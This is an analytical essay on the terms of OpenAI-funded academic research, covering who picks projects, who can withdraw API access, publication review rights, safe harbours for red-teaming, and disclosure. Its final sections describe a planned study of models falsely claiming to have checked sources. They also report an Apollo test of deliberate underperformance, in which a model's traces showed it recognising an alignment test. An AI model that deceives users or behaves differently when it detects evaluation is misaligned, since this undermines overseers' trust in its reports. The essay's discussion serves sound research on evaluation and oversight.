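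Some researchers with company support do speak up. Mohamed Abdalla had received money from the Vector Institute and worked as an intern at Google before he compared technology companies to the tobacco industry. Trišović and Sivaloganathan published unflattering findings about company credits although they had received some from OpenAI. Self-censorship is still plausible, especially among people whose work depends on a company's models, but none of these studies measured it.

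None of these studies measured an effect of NextGenAI either. The papers that Gnewuch and Ruas analysed end in 2022, three years before the consortium began, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not include OpenAI among the four companies they studied. Researchers studying the consortium itself would have little data so far, because its members have published few results and the rejected proposals are not public.

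## Which terms protect a funded researcher, and which does OpenAI offer?

The terms of an award show where a funder could influence the research. The funder may have a say in who gets the money, who keeps access to the models, who sees the results first, when a paper comes out, what researchers may disclose, and whether they get another grant. No NextGenAI contract appears to be public. The best evidence is the members' calls for proposals, OpenAI's own policies, and universities' standard rules for sponsors, though universities can make exceptions.

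### Who chooses the projects

Researchers are safest when the funder supports a broad subject and leaves the choice of projects to an outside body. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes closest to this. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) makes up about a fifth of the project's £27 million fund, to which governments, charities and rival companies also contribute. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection, which is plausible because the process was already under way when the company joined. But the fund supports research on keeping AI under control, so it is unlikely to pay for a study of OpenAI's lobbying.

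At Michigan, a university committee draws up a shortlist, discusses it with OpenAI, and then chooses the winners jointly with the company, according to the call reproduced in Granted AI's *UM/OpenAI NextGenAI Research Initiative*. OpenAI apparently cannot select a proposal that the committee has rejected, but it can object to a finalist. The committee also considers how well each proposal uses the collaboration, including access to OpenAI's models. A team that wants to study another company's open-weight models is therefore at a disadvantage, even though Michigan can buy its compute from any provider.

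At Texas A&M, a university committee chooses the projects, so OpenAI has no obvious way to block a particular critic. But the committee's first criterion, according to the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science, is whether a project fits the programme's mission of AI literacy, which makes most research on the company's conduct ineligible. Mississippi's internal competition is for projects that would "benefit from OpenAI's support".

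A steering group at Oxford's AI centre allocates the university's general grants, but only to researchers working on projects with OpenAI. If the company has to agree to each collaboration, it can veto a project before the steering group meets. For the Oxford Martin School programme, researchers apply to the school, which pays half the cost. That should give the school some bargaining power, since it could run a smaller programme alone, but the public call doesn't make clear whether OpenAI helps to pick the winner.

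OpenAI itself selects the projects in the Economic Research Exchange, which it launched in June 2026 to pay academics to study AI's economic effects using OpenAI's data. In the request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) puts relevance to its own team's priority questions first among the criteria. Some of those questions are awkward for the company, such as who is not benefiting from AI and whether businesses are becoming dependent on a few platforms. The first cohort has 14 teams, including economists at Harvard and Duke.

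OpenAI also chose the 14 policy projects it funded in August 2026, from more than 400 responses. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited the recipients to challenge OpenAI's assumptions but did not list the rejected proposals.

### Who can withdraw access

A researcher needs access that lasts for the whole study, and a promise that the company won't end that access over the findings. Michigan's compute funding offers good protection, because OpenAI cannot switch off an experiment if the team rents chips from another provider and runs an open-weight model.

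API credits come with much less protection. Under a standard OpenAI services agreement from May 2025, the company can suspend a customer that breaks its policies. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but it can suspend the customer without notice. Researchers in the Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 in credits, must also follow the usage policies. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, safety researchers who believe they were suspended by mistake can appeal, but the appeal goes to the company itself.

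OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "unsolicited safety testing" and the circumvention of the company's safeguards, but permit research, model evaluation and benchmarking. They do not define unsolicited testing, so a researcher cannot tell exactly which evaluations are allowed. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, an older document that mentions GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes papers on its models' weaknesses and does not require approval. OpenAI probably tolerates most academic testing, but a researcher with a two-year project may want a firmer assurance.

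### A safe harbour for testers

Many software companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed a similar promise, called a legal safe harbour, for people who test AI models, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). It also proposed a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts. The technical safe harbour probably matters more to most academics, because a company is more likely to close an account than to sue a professor.

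Criminals could claim to be researchers, but AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that the legal protection would cover only people who follow the company's disclosure rules and can justify their actions afterwards, in court if necessary. This works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company may have to stop an attack before it knows who is behind it. Universities could help by vouching for their staff in advance.

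Companies have adopted only part of the proposed safe harbour for researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. It also reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after an early draft of the proposal, but the scope remained ambiguous, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

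In March 2026, OpenAI began inviting the public to report safety problems other than ordinary security flaws through its Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the programme covers risks such as tricking an AI agent into leaking data. A study of misleading answers is a less obvious fit.

HackerOne, a company that helps businesses find security flaws, has drawn up a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. It can help researchers only where AI companies adopt it. American law still gives good-faith AI researchers no clear protection of their own, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

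### Who sees the results, and who can hold them up

Universities usually let a sponsor read a paper before publication but not veto it. The University of Michigan's *Guide and Term Sheet for Negotiating with ORSP* calls this "Review, Not Approve." Sponsors get at least 30 days to look for their own confidential information and for patentable inventions. A patent application can add another 60 to 90 days. Sponsors cannot treat the results themselves as confidential.

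Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives sponsors up to 30 days to review a paper, with 30 more if necessary. Sponsors may comment but may not demand changes, and researchers keep the right to discuss their results informally with students and colleagues. MIT allows sponsors only a limited review for proprietary information and a short delay for patents.

These rules have exceptions. The University of Michigan's *Openness in Research and Publications Restrictions* lets a sponsor approve papers, or delay them for more than 180 days, only with the consent of the lead researcher, the department chair, the dean and finally the vice president for research. This is a good safeguard because several people have to take responsibility for the restriction.

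The Economic Research Exchange gives OpenAI a larger role than these university rules normally allow. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, and they or their assistants do the hands-on work. But they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and put any publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI has not published a time limit for the review or said what happens if the two sides disagree. It described the terms as preliminary, so the signed agreements may protect researchers more or less than these terms do.

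Sharing early findings can improve a study because OpenAI's staff know the data and may catch a mistake. It also gives the company time to argue against an unwelcome result before the researchers have settled on it.

OpenAI has asked for more control when outside groups test unreleased models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, one of which requires "review and approval in writing" before any publication. Results from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date count as confidential. The definition covers individual versions of a model, so a tester who found a fault in an early version might still have to keep it confidential after OpenAI released a later version. Another extract lifts the confidentiality duty for noncommercial papers about publicly available versions. OpenAI also says it never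 makes payment depend on the results.

### Does OpenAI need this much control?

OpenAI gives four reasons for reviewing papers from the Exchange: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and appropriate context. Narrower terms would meet most of them.

Privacy is the best reason for OpenAI to check a paper before publication, because a table about a very small group of users could reveal something about one of them. OpenAI could have 30 days to identify such details and require the researchers to remove them, without any say over the conclusions. It has already reduced the risk by refusing to share any conversation data. A similar rule would work for legal problems if OpenAI had to name the specific problem in writing.

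The case for an accuracy review is also reasonable, because a company may know facts that affect the results, such as Meta's emergency changes to its feed. But a company can point out such facts without the power to block publication. If the authors disagree, OpenAI can publish its objections.

"Appropriate context" is the weakest reason for a veto, because a funder could ask for more context in almost any critical paper. A right to comment is also enough to let the funder add that context.

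Research on unreleased models is a harder case because a paper could reveal a secret feature or give criminals a working method of attack, and a 30-day limit on delaying publication may not leave enough time to fix the flaw. A longer delay with a fixed end would make sense, but a permanent right to approve papers goes further than the problem requires.

### Disclosure and the next grant

Readers need to know who paid for a study and on what terms. Michigan insists on the right to disclose its sponsors' identities, which should rule out secret funding like FrontierMath's. OpenAI's standard services agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, that could include a line in a paper thanking OpenAI for credits. OpenAI probably wouldn't object, but a researcher should get permission at the start. The terms of OpenAI's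 contracts with outside testers are themselves confidential, according to the extracts it chose to publish.

The prospect of another grant can influence a researcher even when the contract protects the current paper. The Exchange offers a one-time grant of $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $115,000 if the monthly payments continue for a year. A one-time grant removes the fear of losing a renewal, but an economist who has built a career on OpenAI's data will still need the company's permission for the next study. Michigan described its call as a first stage, and OpenAI would presumably help choose later winners too.

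A pooled fund such as the Alignment Project is safer for researchers. If OpenAI disliked a paper the project had funded, it could stop contributing, but it could not easily punish the author alone.

The table compares the programmes. "Not public" means that the available calls, policies and announcements do not settle the point.

| Programme | Who chooses | Access | Results and publication | Length and renewal |
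|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextGenAI at Michigan | university and OpenAI jointly | API credits; compute from any provider | award terms not public; university standard is review without approval | 12 months; renewal not public |
| NextGenAI at Texas A&M | university, within AI literacy | API credits under an OpenAI business agreement | OpenAI's rights not public | one year; renewal not public |
| Oxford general grants | university, for work with OpenAI | terms not public | not public | not public |
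| Oxford Martin School | OpenAI's role not public | API credits and compute funding | not public | not public |
| Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | approved data under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI sees interim findings and reviews papers; time limit not public | 2 to 12 months; one-time grant |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | optional compute | not public | renewal not public |
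| Researcher Access Program | OpenAI | public models under the usage policies | papers welcome; no stated approval rule | 12 months; no renewal of credits |
| August 2026 policy grants | OpenAI | API credits | not public | six months; renewal not public |
| Testing of unreleased models | OpenAI | early models, sometimes with reasoning records | written approval in one contract extract | not public |

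### Testing whether OpenAI's models deceive users

Suppose an academic wants to measure how often OpenAI's models deceive users, for example by claiming to have checked a source they never opened. The Economic Research Exchange is a poor fit because it covers economics and does not share conversations. Texas A&M might pay for a course that teaches students to spot false claims, but probably not for the study. Michigan's call covers new ways to evaluate AI, and the project would score well for using OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would help decide whether to fund this study of its own models.

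The Researcher Access Program could pay for a first experiment. At two cents per conversation, $1,000 would buy 50,000 conversations. The academic could give the model ordinary tasks, record which sources it opened, and compare that record with its answers. This looks like permitted evaluation, but OpenAI might call it unsolicited safety testing. Breaking the model's safeguards to extract an admission would be much riskier. OpenAI grants written exceptions case by case, so the academic could ask for one, but the company would then know about the test and could refuse.

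The experiment would count false claims but would not always show which were deceptive and which were honest mistakes. Reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate steps, can help distinguish the two. OpenAI shares them with METR and Apollo, two organisations that test AI models, according to its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Apollo's work shows why this access matters. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, which looked reassuring, but in 52% of the samples the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A researcher who saw only the answers would have missed those signs.

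The academic therefore faces a trade-off, because the testers with the deepest access may also need OpenAI's approval to publish. The best plan is probably to get funding and model access separately. The Alignment Project could fund the work, the academic could buy API access at the normal price, and the team could study the inner workings of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, on its own chips. The findings might not hold for OpenAI's strongest models, but the company would have no contractual right to block publication.

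### Questions to settle before signing

- Who is signing, the university or the academic? University rules on sponsored research may not cover a gift or a private consulting contract.
- Can OpenAI approve the paper, or only review it? The University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* tells negotiators to replace "approve" and "consent" with "review", and suggests a limit of 10 to 60 days. The contract should let the authors publish if OpenAI misses the deadline.
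- What counts as confidential? It should be information that OpenAI supplied and marked, and never the results.
- Can the authors name OpenAI as their funder and publish the terms of the award?
- Does OpenAI permit the planned tests in writing, and will it give notice before it suspends the account?
- If access ends early, can the team keep the cash and spend it on another company's models?
- Who will decide on the next grant, and does OpenAI have a vote?
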